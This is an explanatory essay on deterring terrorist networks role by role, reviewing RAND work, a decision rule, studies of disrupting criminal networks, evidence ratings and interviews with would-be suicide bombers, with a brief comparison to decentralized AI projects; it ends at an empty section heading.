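# Deterring terrorist networks role by role, and what it implies for decentralized AI projects

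## What does it mean to split a terrorist network into roles?

Deterrence means preventing an act by giving people reason to expect that it will bring them too much harm or achieve nothing. It was central to American strategy during the Cold War. The United States threatened nuclear retaliation, and the Soviet leaders, who had cities and a state to lose, had reason to hold back. After al Qaeda's attacks of September 11, 2001, many officials and scholars doubted that deterrence could work against suicide attackers. Others answered that many people in a terrorist network do not intend to die. Somebody has to lead the network, fund it, supply it, recruit for it and tell its members that their violence is righteous. Each of these functions is a role, and people in different roles have different things to lose, such as money, liberty, family or standing. A person's stake is whatever they would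 lose if somebody carried out a threat.

Decentralized AI projects build or run AI models with people and computers in many places and under many owners. Like terrorist networks, they depend on people in separate roles, such as funders, programmers, donors of computing power and users. This raises the question of whether pressure on such a project would also work role by role. The comparison is only structural, since most people in these projects act lawfully.

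### Punishment, denial and the claim that neither works

During the Cold War, the political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished two forms of deterrence. Deterrence by punishment means threatening to harm something an actor values if they go ahead with an act, for example by threatening to seize a financier's bank accounts. Deterrence by denial means convincing the actor that the act will fail or gain nothing, for example by locking cockpit doors.

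*Deterring Terrorism: It Can Be Done* (Trager and Zagorcheva, 2005) adapts both definitions to terrorism. In its version, the trigger for punishment can be an attack or an earlier step that the government believes will lead to one. Denial includes guards and barriers as well as a government's visible refusal to make concessions under attack.

Both forms work only if the person understands the threat and lets potential gains and losses affect the decision to some degree. Punishment also requires that the government be able to reach something the person values more than whatever the act is likely to bring. The person must believe that the punishment will follow the act and that it will not follow if the act never happens. Without the second belief, the person has no reason to comply. Trager and Zagorcheva therefore treat deterrence as a kind of bargain, which is possible only if there is some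 outcome that both sides prefer to doing their worst to each other.

After 2001, a common view was that terrorists fail these conditions altogether. Kroenig and Pavel (2012) recount in *How to Deter Terrorism* that analysts considered terrorists, unlike the Soviet leaders, irrational and willing to accept any consequence, including death. Trager and Zagorcheva collected other statements of this view. The political scientist Robert Pape wrote that people willing to die do not fear punishment or anything else. Another political scientist, Richard Betts, observed that terrorists "lack a return address", meaning that a state has nothing to retaliate against if a group has no territory to defend and no population to govern. President George W. Bush declared in his 2002 National Security Strategy that "traditional concepts of deterrence will not work against a terrorist enemy".

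All of this is about the attacker, or the group as a whole, and it applies much less to a rich man in the Gulf with a house, a business and children.

### The actors and what they value

*Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism* (Davis and Jenkins, 2002) gives the fullest early version of that reply. Paul Davis and Brian Michael Jenkins wrote it at RAND, an American policy research institute, for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm. The agency's director had asked how to think about deterring terrorists, and specifically what members of al Qaeda valued and how the United States could put those things at risk. The project took six months, and a team at the Institute for Defense Analyses worked on the same problem in parallel.

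Davis and Jenkins thought that most discussion went wrong by asking whether anyone could deter "al Qaeda", a name that can mean Osama bin Laden and his circle or everyone whose work keeps the organization going. They thought that bin Laden and his circle generally could not be deterred, but that some people in the wider organization could be deterred from some acts. They proposed always asking which effort might influence whom, toward or away from doing what, and in which circumstances.

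Their diagram of the "terrorist system" shows eight kinds of actor: top leaders, lieutenants, foot soldiers, recruiters, outside suppliers and facilitators (including financiers), heads of supportive states, the parts of a population that shelter a group and provide its recruits, and sources of moral and religious support, such as preachers in neighborhood mosques. The argument rests on the contrast between bin Laden, who may have felt he had nothing to lose, and the wealthy Arabs who financed him while living comfortably at home. Even a foot soldier who will give his life has a stake, because he still wants the mission to succeed.

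From this list they built a table that pairs roles with the things their holders value and the steps the United States might take.

| Role | What people in it value | What the United States might do |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Power; the cause; family, tribe and comrades | Use disinformation to set leaders against one another; persuade them that attacking the United States damages the cause; make operations riskier; get governments to stop rewards to families, withdraw their privileges, and harass leaders and hurt them financially |
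| Foot soldiers | The cause and the excitement; family, tribe and comrades | Make operations riskier; keep winning, so that the cause looks like folly; apply the same family measures |
| Financiers and similar backers | The cause; wealth, power and life; family, tribe and comrades | Discredit the cause within Islam and society; bring about loss of wealth, prison, death or disgrace; apply the same family measures |
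| Logisticians | No entry | Bring about prison, death or disgrace |
| State supporters | Power; their own political goals | Launch selected strikes and incursions; impose military, political and economic sanctions; shun them; persuade them that attacks on the United States hurt their goals, and offer other routes to those goals |
| Populations | Survival; their grievances; the cause | Offer hope through a peace process, aid and liberalization; widen the range of views people hear; remind them of American successes and of local suppression |
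| Religious leaders | Power and status; their own and their families' welfare | Discredit them, warn them off, watch them and cut off their funds; bring about prison, death or disgrace, and keep benefits from their families |

The table includes many measures other than deterrent threats. Disinformation that sets leaders quarreling disrupts a group whether or not it frightens anyone, and aid and a peace process are inducements. The table omits lieutenants and recruiters, who appear in the diagram, and for logisticians it lists the threats of prison and death but not what they care about. More important for judging the idea, the table lists options but no results. Davis and Jenkins thought most of the entries too straightforward to discuss, so each row is best taken as a hypothesis about the people in that role. The table also doesn't show how easily a network could replace a financier or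 supplier who was scared off.

Davis and Jenkins thought the United States could exploit terrorist leaders' mistrust of one another. They also discussed terrorists' families. Many people had recommended threatening relatives as if that were simple and moral, which Davis and Jenkins doubted. At a minimum, they wanted to end rewards for families, because the families of Palestinian suicide attackers were then receiving both honor and money. A harsher step would be to withhold travel and business privileges from relatives, which they conceded was perhaps unfair, though less unfair than violence. *Deterrence, Terrorism, and American Values* goes much further, arguing that the United States could not effectively deter the elements of a terrorist organization without adopting policies that conflict with its own core values. This objection is strongest against penalizing a relative who has done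 nothing, and has little force against arresting a man who knowingly buys explosives. Davis and Jenkins also wanted limits, and described indefinite solitary detention without a lawyer, for people who had committed no serious crime, as completely unacceptable.

### Motives, careers and beliefs

A person's role shows what they might lose but not whether they would ever compromise, so Davis and Jenkins also distinguished between two types of terrorist.

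The terrorists Davis and Jenkins labeled Type A live for the action itself, or for a religious or other commitment that no concession will satisfy. They may state political goals, but they change them as needed to carry on. Davis and Jenkins thought governments must usually destroy such groups, or at times isolate or deflect them. Type B terrorists can be just as ruthless, but they have definite goals and stop when they no longer need violence to achieve them. Some end up with honorable places in society. Governments need to suppress Type B terrorists first and then give some attention to their grievance, or the terrorism will return.

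Bin Laden and his senior colleagues were Type A in this scheme, while many elements of the larger al Qaeda system were Type B. That mixture is a large part of the case for treating people differently by role. It also makes a policy of toughness alone risky, since such a policy can make heroes of Type A leaders whom the rest would otherwise repudiate. The distinction is based on a quick review of the history of terrorism, mostly unpublished work by a RAND colleague. It is probably easier to draw afterward than at the time, because Type A's insatiable appetite is hard to recognize before somebody has tried to satisfy it.

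Other divisions follow a single person through time. Davis and Jenkins describe a recruit who starts out disaffected, though not necessarily poor or uneducated. Friends, teachers or preachers expose him to new ideas. The organization gives him small tasks, perhaps as a test, and admits him. At a training camp he absorbs more doctrine and bonds with others like him. Then he returns to ordinary society, often as a student, with instructions to behave normally, while the organization keeps in touch until it wants him for an attack. Davis and Jenkins admit that they do not know all the details and that the path must vary. They are looking for points where someone could intervene. Destroying the Afghan camps interrupted training and warned other governments against hosting replacements. Closer monitoring of visitors, with databases that agencies share, might catch a recruit when he returns to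 normal life.

They also suggested that the decision to die as a martyr while killing civilians depends on certainty that the act is right, profound dismay about the future without it, belief in a heavenly reward, and belief that loved ones will benefit or at least not suffer unreasonably. A respected cleric might weaken the certainty or the hope of heaven, and ending payments to families might weaken the belief that loved ones will benefit. The attacker is the hardest person to threaten, but on this account relies on ideas supplied by other people, some of whom have jobs and reputations to lose.

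Another diagram shows the pressures on a terrorist who is considering an act. Fear of American power, doubt about whether the operation will work, and risk to family, possessions or the cause all favor restraint. Hatred of the United States and religious zeal favor acting. American conduct appears on both sides because some of it produces fear and some produces hatred. Davis and Jenkins wanted analysts to divide the network in several ways, since each reveals different opportunities for deterrence, and they did not claim that any one division was correct.

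### Why "influence" and not deterrence

By the end of the project, Davis and Jenkins had concluded that the concept of deterrence was "both too limiting and too naive", and they proposed "influence" instead.

Their ladder of influences runs from mild to violent. The lowest rung is co-optation, which means bringing a person into a group so that he acquires a stake in how it fares. The next rungs are positive inducement, persuasion by argument, and dissuasion, which turns someone away from a course of action by convincing him that it is unwise. Deterrence proper starts above these, with threats, then measures that raise risk and cause disruption, then denial by defeating attacks. The three highest rungs are punishing, defeating and crushing today's enemy to deter the next one. Yet they immediately cautioned that climbing rung by rung is a Cold War notion, and that they wanted a portfolio instead,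 in which a government might jail one member of a system while offering another a way out.

Deterrence is "limiting" as a concept because many of the rungs involve no threat. It is naive because deterrence ordinarily works as a trade, and Davis and Jenkins could not see what the trade would be when the United States was trying to eradicate terrorist organizations and those organizations knew it. The promise that punishment needs in order to deter is missing, since an organization that expects to be destroyed anyway gains nothing by restraint. The difficulty is presumably smaller for a financier or a foreign official, who can believe that the Americans will leave him alone once he stops helping.

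Trager and Zagorcheva later quoted the "too naive" line as an example of the case against deterring terrorists. Although the line does make that case, it somewhat misrepresents the monograph, in which Davis and Jenkins state that governments can often deter terrorists' supporters. Much of the disagreement is over vocabulary. Trager and Zagorcheva reserve "deterrence" for cases in which the deterrer itself imposes negative consequences, which excludes persuasion, while Davis and Jenkins wanted to combine persuasion and threats in one strategy under one name.

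### States that back terrorists, and states that hold the levers

Davis and Jenkins wrote beside their table that "finding levers is the easy part," and that it was harder to get friendly governments to use them, and to use them reasonably. The United States could not itself withdraw a Saudi family's privileges or restrain an Egyptian preacher. Many of the firmer measures in the table could be taken only by Saudi Arabia, Egypt and their neighbors, and the same problem arose to a lesser degree with Britain and Germany. European governments had begun crackdowns soon after September 11, and Egypt and Pakistan were doing more by the time of writing. Reports on Saudi Arabia conflicted. Its rulers shared interests with the United States and were probably al Qaeda's ultimate target, but acting against extremist teaching might mean confronting a religious establishment that had long enjoyed considerable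 autonomy. The United States also wanted to press these same rulers toward democracy, which made them less willing to help. An American plan to deter people role by role therefore also depends on persuading governments that have their own reasons to go slowly.

States are also a role in the scheme. A government that shelters or equips terrorists has territory, officials and a known location, which a hidden cell lacks, so even skeptics about deterring terrorists have tended to make an exception for state sponsors. Trager and Zagorcheva point out that the Bush administration's 2003 strategy for combating terrorism discussed deterring such states at length but otherwise made no explicit reference to deterrence. They also note that a failing state may want money badly enough to sell weapons or expertise, and that a capable sponsor may get away with supporting small attacks. But a powerful victim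 will probably scale its response to the damage, so they expect threats to work best against sponsorship of the largest attacks. Davis and Jenkins wanted to go further on weapons of mass destruction. They wanted Washington to announce that any state or organization that merely tolerated terrorists' acquisition of such weapons would face its full wrath, on a lower standard of proof than usual.

### From two panels in 2002 to the present

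The list of roles is slightly older than the RAND monograph. Its core appears in a paragraph of the National Research Council's *Making the Nation Safer* (2002), a large study of science and technology in counterterrorism, which says that a bin Laden may be beyond deterrence but his organization's financiers and state supporters may well be deterrable. The agreement between the two works is weaker support than it looks because they are not fully independent. The Council's passage draws in part on a working paper by Davis, and Davis and Jenkins credit Davis's work for that study as the first version of their list.

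A different panel of the National Research Council took the opposite course the same year in *Discouraging Terrorism* (2002). Its charge included nearly the same question that the Pentagon had put to RAND: what do terrorists value? The panel judged that it would be irresponsible to list such things with matching threats, much as Davis and Jenkins's table does. The panel reasoned that terrorists hide what they value, so outsiders must guess from targets and statements, and that what terrorists value shifts with their opportunities, their leaders, their supporters and the behavior of their enemies. It did name several likely candidates, including families, comrades, weapons and money, but did not match them with threats.

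The panel's doubts about deterrence were practical. A threat has to be clearly communicated, credible and severe enough to hurt, but terrorists avoid direct communication with their enemy and distrust whatever it says. Retaliation may also suit them, because it lets them pose as victims and win over the uncommitted. This is one form of backlash, an increase in violence or support caused by a measure meant to reduce it. The panel added that it may be unclear who "they" are, since terrorists are probably "a diverse coalition of people" who don't fully control their own forces. This is a strong objection to threatening the group as a whole. The role-by-role approach starts from the same premise, because it needs the coalition to be diverse.

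The panel recommended combining threats with work through third parties, above all the states that host terrorists. It said these states should face threats themselves and could also carry messages that terrorists would not believe from Washington. The panel speculated that the Taliban might have discouraged al Qaeda's attack if they had believed it would cost them Afghanistan.

Later writers mostly kept the list of roles and argued over how to use it. Trager and Zagorcheva took the list from Davis and Jenkins and tied it to motivation, meaning how far people rank political goals above life, liberty, property and social standing. Financiers are sometimes less fanatical than others and so easier to deter. For the most committed, they proposed putting their political goals at risk, with a rebel movement in the southern Philippines as the main case. The idea also reached the US government. According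 to the Atlantic Council's *Deterrence for the post-9/11 era*, the journalists Eric Schmitt and Thom Shanker, in their book *Counterstrike*, credit Kroenig and Pavel with a part in the first US government-wide strategy for deterring terrorist networks. Kroenig and Pavel's briefing called for combining economic, diplomatic, military, political and psychological efforts. In 2012 Wenger and Wilner's collection *Deterring Terrorism* set out to identify when and where deterrence works on terrorists. Davis's chapter in it, *Toward an Analytic Basis for Influence Strategy in Counterterrorism* (2012), used models of terrorists' decisions to look for the actors most open to influence. Alex Wilner had by then added deterrence by delegitimization, which attacks the religious, moral or political justification for a group's violence. His *Deterring Rational Fanatics* (2015) extended the defense of deterrence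 to rogue states and cyber warriors.

Sin (2024), in *Conceptualizing Deterrence of Terrorism in the Era of Strategic Competition*, restates the idea as "disaggregating" terrorism. Sin divides it by activity (recruitment, financing, training, acquiring weapons, and planning and carrying out an attack) and by the people involved, from leaders and financiers to religious ideologues and sympathetic members of a community. The stakes Sin lists are less material than those in the RAND table, and include popularity, legitimacy, prestige and group cohesion. Sin also discusses state sponsors, who can be targets of triangular or indirect deterrence, in which a government pressures a third party that can in turn pressure the group. For example, the United States might tell Iran that it will hold Iran responsible for any attack by Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement that Iran supports.

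Sin adds that the goal of deterrence must be stated precisely. Deterring terrorism as a tactic means steering a group away from a certain target or method. Deterring it as a strategy means getting the group to give up violence, which Sin expects to depend more on incentives than on punishment. A drone strike could serve either purpose, depending on whom it kills. Losing a bomb maker may only move a group from bombs to guns, whereas losing a leader who insists on violence may let the remaining leaders consider another course. These examples are hypothetical, but they show how a measure can succeed completely against the person in a role and still leave the group free to attack by other means, a possibility the RAND table leaves open.

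## When does deterring one role stop an attack?

A threat against one role stops an attack only if the person in that role backs out and the network fails to find a replacement. For example, deterring a financier makes no difference if his cousin provides the money instead. Trager and Zagorcheva discuss the person's choice for several pages and the supply of substitutes in a footnote, but the supply of substitutes may matter more.

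### A rule for one person's choice

Trager and Zagorcheva treat a plot as a series of stages, and expect a terrorist or supporter to weigh risk against likely gain at each one. A threat deters the person when the risks of detection and punishment outweigh the benefits of a successful attack multiplied by its probability of success. They give the rule in words, but it is easy to write in symbols:

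qC > pB

Here q is the probability that the authorities will catch and punish the person for taking part, and C is how bad that punishment would be for them. p is the probability, judged from the current stage, that the attack will eventually succeed, and B is what a successful attack is worth to the person, whether politically, religiously or personally. All four are the person's own estimates, so if a government quietly gets better at tracing money, q doesn't change until donors notice.

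Threats of punishment raise q or C on the left side, while denial mainly lowers p on the right. Dividing both sides by C shows that the chance of punishment has to exceed pB/C.

This threshold can vary widely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a would-be attacker values success at 100 and rates the harm of punishment at 50. A financier cares less about the cause and has more to lose, so he values success at 20 and rates the harm of punishment at 200. Only the ratio matters, so the units are arbitrary.

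| Person and stage | B | C | p | Chance of punishment needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker, early | 100 | 50 | 0.1 | Above 0.2 |
| Attacker, late | 100 | 50 | 0.8 | Above 1.6, which is impossible |
| Financier, early | 20 | 200 | 0.1 | Above 0.01 |
| Financier, late | 20 | 200 | 0.8 | Above 0.08 |

Late in the plot, no threat of this punishment can stop the attacker, because even if punishment were certain he would lose 50, against an expected gain of 80. The financier stays out at the beginning if he thinks the chance of punishment is slightly above 1%, and late in the plot if he thinks it is slightly above 8%. The whole case for treating people differently by role rests on B being twice C for the attacker but a tenth of C for the financier.

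The rule leaves out some things that matter in practice, such as what happens to people who do nothing. Suppose the police arrest 30% of a group's sympathizers who do nothing and 35% of those who send money. Sending money then raises the risk of arrest by only five percentage points, so the rule should use 0.05. Mass arrests can therefore make the threat of arrest look more severe while weakening it as a deterrent.

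The rule also assumes that the person's reward depends on the attack. A smuggler who is paid in advance keeps his reward whether or not the bomb goes off, and so does a donor who gives because his friends expect it. A low p doesn't discourage either of them, so the government has to rely on q and C. A small donor who cares only about the outcome may see that his own money barely improves the odds, so a mild threat should be enough to deter him. But losing him would then do the network little harm.

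### Early and late stages of a plot

The September 11 plot took years to prepare. According to Trager and Zagorcheva, Mohamed Atta, who led the hijackers, and his associates in Hamburg arranged financing, visas, accommodation and flight lessons, selected targets and kept recruiting. Each of these steps gave intelligence services or the police a chance to intervene. People who debate only whether a suicide attacker can be deterred in the last minute before the act overlook these earlier chances.

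They recommend threatening people at early stages, when success is still unlikely. In the example above, p is 0.8 at the late stage and 0.1 at the early one, so the chance of punishment needed to deter is also eight times lower at the early stage. The punishment can also be milder, because someone who would give his life if success were certain may be unwilling to start on something that could easily fail.

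The rule gives another reason to expect early threats to work better, though Trager and Zagorcheva do not spell it out. A plotter has less risk of capture ahead of him with each stage he completes. If a plot has five stages, each with a 10% chance of capture, he faces a 41% chance of capture at the start but only 10% when he reaches the final stage. By then he also has more reason to continue, because the plot is more likely to succeed.

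But, as they concede, early stages are often the hardest to detect. Rearranged, the rule requires q/p, the chance of capture divided by the chance of success, to be greater than B/C. An early threat is therefore more effective only if the chance of capture shrinks by a smaller proportion than the chance of success. Suppose the police would catch 40% of people on their way to an attack that has an 80% chance of succeeding, but only 2% of people taking the first steps in a plot that has a 10% chance. Then q/p is 0.5 late and 0.2 early, so the early threat is weaker.

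Early steps also look like ordinary life. Most people who take flying lessons, rent apartments or send money abroad are not plotting anything. A government that punishes people on thin evidence this early will punish some of them too, which narrows the gap in risk between taking part in a plot and staying out. Trager and Zagorcheva sensibly tell states to look for people who are less motivated or more visible, and for stages that are early or easier to detect. The "or" matters because the earliest stage may come long before the most visible one.

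A government can't find every financier before an attack, but it can also raise q by concentrating on tracing the money after a large one. Trager and Zagorcheva argue that this makes deterrence a more demanding policy than brute force. Putting one financier out of business might not justify the diplomatic sacrifices needed to get another country to hand him over, but those sacrifices may be worthwhile if punishing him also persuades other donors that the same could happen to them.

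### Replaceability

In a footnote on substitutes, Trager and Zagorcheva explain that they mean threats against whole classes of people a group needs, such as financiers in general. Deterring particular individuals reduces what a group can do only when willing replacements are scarce. In the terrorist networks of their time, they write, replacements were often scarce "to only a limited degree".

Substitutes can quickly undo the effect of a threat. Suppose a threat deters each candidate for a role with probability 0.8. A network with one candidate fills the role 20% of the time, and a network with three fills it 49% of the time. A network with ten fails only if all ten refuse. The chance of that is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 11%, so the network fills the role about 89% of the time. To bring that back down to 20%, the threat would have to deter each candidate with a probability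 of almost 98%.

These numbers are again only an illustration, and they assume that the candidates decide independently and that one willing person is enough. If a single arrest or a respected cleric's ruling deters all ten candidates together, they may behave almost like one, and the network might fill the role as little as 20% of the time. If they decide independently but the network needs three of them to agree, it succeeds only about 32% of the time. A role that needs several people is therefore easier to keep unfilled than the number of candidates suggests.

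An attack usually needs several roles filled at once, so a government can do more by deterring one role with few candidates than several roles with many. Suppose a plot needs a specialist, for which there is one candidate, and a driver, a courier and a landlord, for each of which there are ten. If each threat has the same 0.8 chance of deterring a candidate, threatening only the specialist leaves the network able to fill every role 20% of the time. Threatening only the candidates for the other three roles leaves it able to fill every role 71% of the time.

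The people in a scarce role may not be the easiest to deter. Under the qC > pB rule, the easiest to deter are those with a lot to lose and little zeal, but some of them are easy to replace, and an irreplaceable specialist may be too committed to be deterred. A network may also manage without the scarce role, as in Sin's example of the lost bomb maker.

### What happens when police take people out of criminal networks

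Much of the evidence on replacement comes from organized crime. In 2020, French, British and Dutch authorities made more than 800 arrests in a joint campaign, Operation Venetic. Within months, Dutch authorities reported massive drug seizures in Rotterdam, and British drug markets soon rebounded to record levels. *The Paradox of Intervention* (van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees, 2025) treats this as a typical failure and tries to explain it.

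The intelligence data came from the Dutch National Police, covered 2006 to 2023, and recorded who worked with whom and in which roles. The roles included financier, transporter, broker, supplier, coordinator and security guard, and one person could hold as many as nine. People mostly dealt with others whose roles differed from their own, which suggests little duplication among any one person's immediate contacts. On its face, this should make losing a specialist disruptive.

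van Elteren and colleagues then built a computer model in which simulated people weigh costs against benefits, as in Trager and Zagorcheva's rule, and decide whether to take part in crime and whom to work with. They adjusted the model until it produced networks like the Dutch ones. The best fit had costs at about a ninth of benefits, along with a good deal of error in people's decisions. Both are bad news for deterrence, since people who face low costs and choose erratically will not respond much to a modest increase in risk.

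In simulations of arrests, many networks returned to their earlier level of crime, especially when the arrests were random. Arresting people by role raised crime in some runs and lowered it in others. Arrests worked best against go-betweens, who connect parts of a network that otherwise have little contact, but even then crime fell only temporarily. In some runs, crime increased while the network became sparser and harder for the police to see.

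The University of Amsterdam's *Could police crackdowns actually help criminal networks* (2025) describes what appears to be the journal version of this research. It reports that arresting key people, or encouraging them to leave crime, could break a network apart, but that the pieces tended to regroup into smaller, better organized units.

Studies of online crime suggest that targeting a few key people does not always disrupt a network more than broad pressure on its marginal members, partly because the result depends on how much of the network is targeted. *The responsiveness of criminal networks to intentional attacks* (Duxbury and Haynie, 2020) simulated attacks on a darknet drug market using records of 16,847 exchanges among 7,295 users. Removing the most structurally important users worked when the attack was large. When the attack reached only a small part of the market, removing many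 marginal users or flooding the market with misleading signals deterred more transactions and buyers.

Real police may not be able to choose their targets as well as simulated police do. Between 2014 and 2016, the Brazilian Federal Police raided a ring that shared images of child sexual abuse on a dark-web forum. *Assessing police topological efficiency in a major sting operation* (da Cunha, MacCarron and colleagues, 2020) found that only 7.4% of the forum's users shared relevant content. The police would have had to target about 60% of those users to break the connections among them completely. Their actual arrests damaged the network about as much as removing people at random would have.

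Recovery can also leave a group more tightly knit than before. *Structural resilience and recovery of a criminal network after disruption* (Diviák, 2024) therefore simulates both the disruption of a real street gang and its recovery.

It is unclear how far this applies to terrorism. Drug trafficking attracts replacements because it pays well, and a cause may not attract them in the same way. But *Explainable multi-agent learning for adaptive terrorist network disruption* cites comparative work in which Mafia-type networks, which rely on personal contact, broke more easily under targeted pressure than decentralized or ideological terrorist networks, though the Mafia-type networks often recovered faster.

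More importantly, an arrest removes one person and may not deter others who could take over the role, whereas a credible threat against everyone who might finance a group also reaches the potential replacements. The crime studies therefore show that networks can absorb the loss of individuals, as one would expect from the footnote. They are weaker evidence about threats that reach a whole class of people, except in cases like Operation Venetic, where the arrests should have frightened others but apparently did not.

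### Likelier punishment or harsher punishment?

Under the rule, doubling the severity of punishment, C, deters as much as doubling its probability, q. If people instead responded to the risk of arrest but not to the length of the sentence, governments would do better to spend on investigators than on prisons.

In 2023, *Arrests and convictions but not sentence length deter terrorism*, by Wolfowicz, Campedelli and colleagues, seemed to answer this question. It studied 28 European Union member states over 16 years and reported that terrorism fell after arrests and convictions rose, but rose slightly after charges rose. It also reported that longer sentences did not deter terrorism and may have provoked more of it. Even taken at face value, the effects were small. A 1% increase in the arrest rate was associated with a 0.017% reduction in the terrorism rate, and a 1% increase in the conviction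 rate with a reduction of about 0.09%.

Fitzgerald (2024), in *Imputations, Inverse Hyperbolic Sines, and Impossible Values*, tried to reproduce these results and could not. The central problem is the measure of terrorism. Wolfowicz and his coauthors said they had applied a standard mathematical transformation to each country's rate of attacks, which turns zero into zero. Yet in country-years with no attacks, their variable took 292 different values. It was also negatively correlated with the real attack rate, so finding that arrests reduce the variable does not show that they reduce terrorism.

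Much of the other data was missing. The study relied on annual reports from Europol, the EU's police agency, which contain no figures on charges and lack sentence lengths for most of the observations. Fitzgerald found that many gaps in the dataset had been filled without disclosure, and estimated that at most 180 of the 420 observations reported for the main models were usable. When he reran a published model as closely as the files allowed, every estimate shrank by at least 77.7%. One version, using the variables he suspected the study had actually used, still agreed with three of its four conclusions about direction and significance. But after he removed the undisclosed values, measured attacks directly and allowed for fixed differences between countries, no effect remained statistically significant once he corrected for testing four effects at once.

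The 2023 finding should therefore carry no weight in the argument about certainty and severity. Fitzgerald's result also does not show that arrests fail to deter. The analysis had at most 180 observations, and nine of the 28 countries recorded no attacks in the whole period, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Even flawless data of this kind would reveal little about roles, because a national total counts a financier's arrest the same as a gunman's.

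Other evidence is mixed. *Does Incapacitation Effectively Deter the Occurrence of Terror Attacks* uses 177 months of data from Israel between 2009 and 2023 and finds that incarceration was consistently associated with less terrorism. But imprisonment stops the prisoner from attacking even if it deters nobody else, and monthly totals cannot easily separate the two effects. *Do arrests (and killings) deter violent extremism* (2025), which compares several settings, warns that findings from one setting may not generalize.

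*Towards a Framework for Dealing with Potential Unintended Consequences of Influence Activities*, a 2011 report for the Pentagon by Ackerman, Asal and colleagues, reviewed research on severity that mostly counts against harsh measures. More militarized operations in Iraq, for example, reduced violence immediately but increased violence against American soldiers in the long run. Military operations are much less targeted than a longer sentence for a convicted financier, so this evidence is more a warning about backlash than a measurement of C.

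Research on replacement and displacement is especially scarce. *Criminal justice interventions for preventing radicalisation, violent extremism and terrorism* maps 70 evaluations, of which 58 concern policing and relatively few courts or prisons. Only one of the 70 measured whether an intervention's benefits spread or the problem moved elsewhere.

### How much evidence supports the role-by-role idea?

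Researchers at the National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism (START), a research center at the University of Maryland, have rated the evidence for this idea directly. Over ten weeks in 2011, they gathered more than 300 hypotheses about influencing violent extremist groups, reduced them to 183, and rated the published evidence for each, according to START's *About the Project*. They used the following scale, which Ackerman and colleagues set out in full.

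| Score | Evidence for the hypothesis |
|---|---|
| −1 | Clear findings against it |
| 0 | None either way |
| 1 | Anecdotes only |
| 2 or 3 | Several studies that disagree, leaning against it (2) or in its favor (3) |
| 4 to 6 | Support from one case study (4), several (5) or a comparison of cases (6) |
| 7 or 8 | Support from one high-quality quantitative analysis (7) or several (8) |
| 9 | Support from both qualitative and quantitative studies |

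Hypothesis 173 is that threatening what terrorists and their supporters hold dear can work if the government understands what people value at different levels of the group and its support network. START's *Threatening what the terrorists and their supporters hold dear* (2012) rates it 1.

The rating rests on three pieces of work. Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist, collected examples, including radical clerics in Britain who stopped giving inflammatory sermons after a 2006 law against glorifying terrorism. Daniel Byman, a scholar of state sponsorship, described how Iran reduced its support for terrorism in the 1990s for fear of more American pressure. Keith Payne, a nuclear strategist, used declassified Soviet documents to show that American and Soviet officials understood nuclear war differently, and argued that better knowledge of Soviet thinking would have made American deterrence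 sounder. START objected that Payne had no comparison case in which a country deterred its adversary more effectively because it understood it better. The other examples also lack a comparison. They show that some people in some roles responded to pressure, but not that fitting the threat to the role worked better than a general threat would have.

A score of 1 means that nobody had tested the idea properly, not that studies had found it wrong. According to START's *Descriptives*, 50 of the 183 hypotheses had no relevant evidence, and for another 57, the studies contradicted one another.

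Six hypotheses earned the highest marks for both evidence and relevance. None is about matching threats to roles, but three bear on the decision rule. The first is that metal detectors and more police at airports reduce hijackings, an example of denial lowering p. The second is that an adversary who sees no benefit in restraint is harder to deter, as with the sympathizer who expects arrest whatever he does. The third is that positive inducements seem to do more than negative ones to get people to leave violent groups, which fits better with Davis and Jenkins's broad idea of influence than with threats alone.

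The START rating dates from 2012, and later work may have improved on it. In a 2024 review of two decades of scholarship, Sin argues that dividing terrorism into parts has shown where threats would work best, but supports this with reasoning and hypothetical cases, not a comparison of results. A proper test would have to follow a threatened role long enough to count both the people who left it or stayed away and the people who replaced them. The story of the British clerics covers only those who left or stayed away, not their replacements.

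## Can suicide attackers themselves be deterred?

Even people who favor deterring terrorist networks role by role often accept Pape's point that punishment does not frighten someone willing to die. *Deterrence, Terrorism, and American Values* repeats the common view that a foot soldier willing to blow himself up in a crowded market is "probably undeterrable".

Davis and Jenkins argued that suicide attackers might be deterred because they still want the mission to succeed and still care what happens to their families. The best evidence on both points comes from the second intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000.

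### What would-be bombers told interviewers

Around 2001, the Israeli psychologist Ariel Merari told CBS News that the only abnormal thing about suicide bombers was a total absence of fear at a certain point, but his later interviews with would-be bombers suggest something quite different.

Between 2002 and 2005, Merari, Fighel and colleagues interviewed 15 would-be bombers and 14 members of Hamas, Palestinian Islamic Jihad and Fatah who had organized suicide attacks (*Making Palestinian "Martyrdom Operations"/"Suicide Attacks"*, 2009). Two-thirds of the would-be bombers said they had hesitated even after volunteering or agreeing to go. This sample overstates doubt, since bombers who never wavered were more likely to be dead. But the organizers' court records are also evidence of doubt, since 36% of the 61 candidates they had prepared abandoned the mission.

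Fear peaked on the way to the target. One man, whom the researchers call Rafik, had volunteered and threatened to join another group if his own did not send him soon. Halfway there he lost his nerve and turned back. His partner felt brave until he put on the explosive belt, and then hesitated more the further he went. A few candidates reached the target but did not press the switch. Merari had once described the filming of a bomber's last statement as the point of no return, but these interviews showed that fear could keep growing after it. This complicates the decision rule in the previous section, under which an attacker becomes harder to deter as success gets closer, because the prospect of death also seems to have weighed more heavily on these men as it got closer.

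Some of the 15 would-be bombers had never been very committed. Recruiters had approached seven of them, including an 18-year-old planning to study abroad, who agreed because he "did not know how to say no" and hoped to leave before his turn came. *"Ordinary People" and "Death Work"* (Berko and Erez, 2005) reports interviews with five women and two men in an Israeli prison for attempted suicide bombings. It found that their reasons were often mundane, sometimes a personal problem that had other solutions, and that would-be bombers were not always willing participants.

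Others may have wanted to die. Tosini's book review, *Ariel Merari, 2010, Driven to Death*, describes how Merari compared the 15 would-be bombers with 12 prisoners convicted of other terrorist offenses. Psychologists found suicidal tendencies in 40% of the would-be bombers and in none of the others. They also judged 60% of the would-be bombers to have a dependent and avoidant personality, against about 17% of the comparison group. Threatening death won't deter someone who wants to die, but someone who gives in easily to a recruiter might also give in to a parent who objects. Tosini cautions that the sample was small and entirely Palestinian, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

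Survival alone does not show that an attacker had second thoughts. A Hoover Institution article reports that 12 of about 22 women who had taken part in suicide missions since 2002 survived, but Israeli officials said second thoughts were not the reason most of them did.

### Does the prospect of failure put attackers off?

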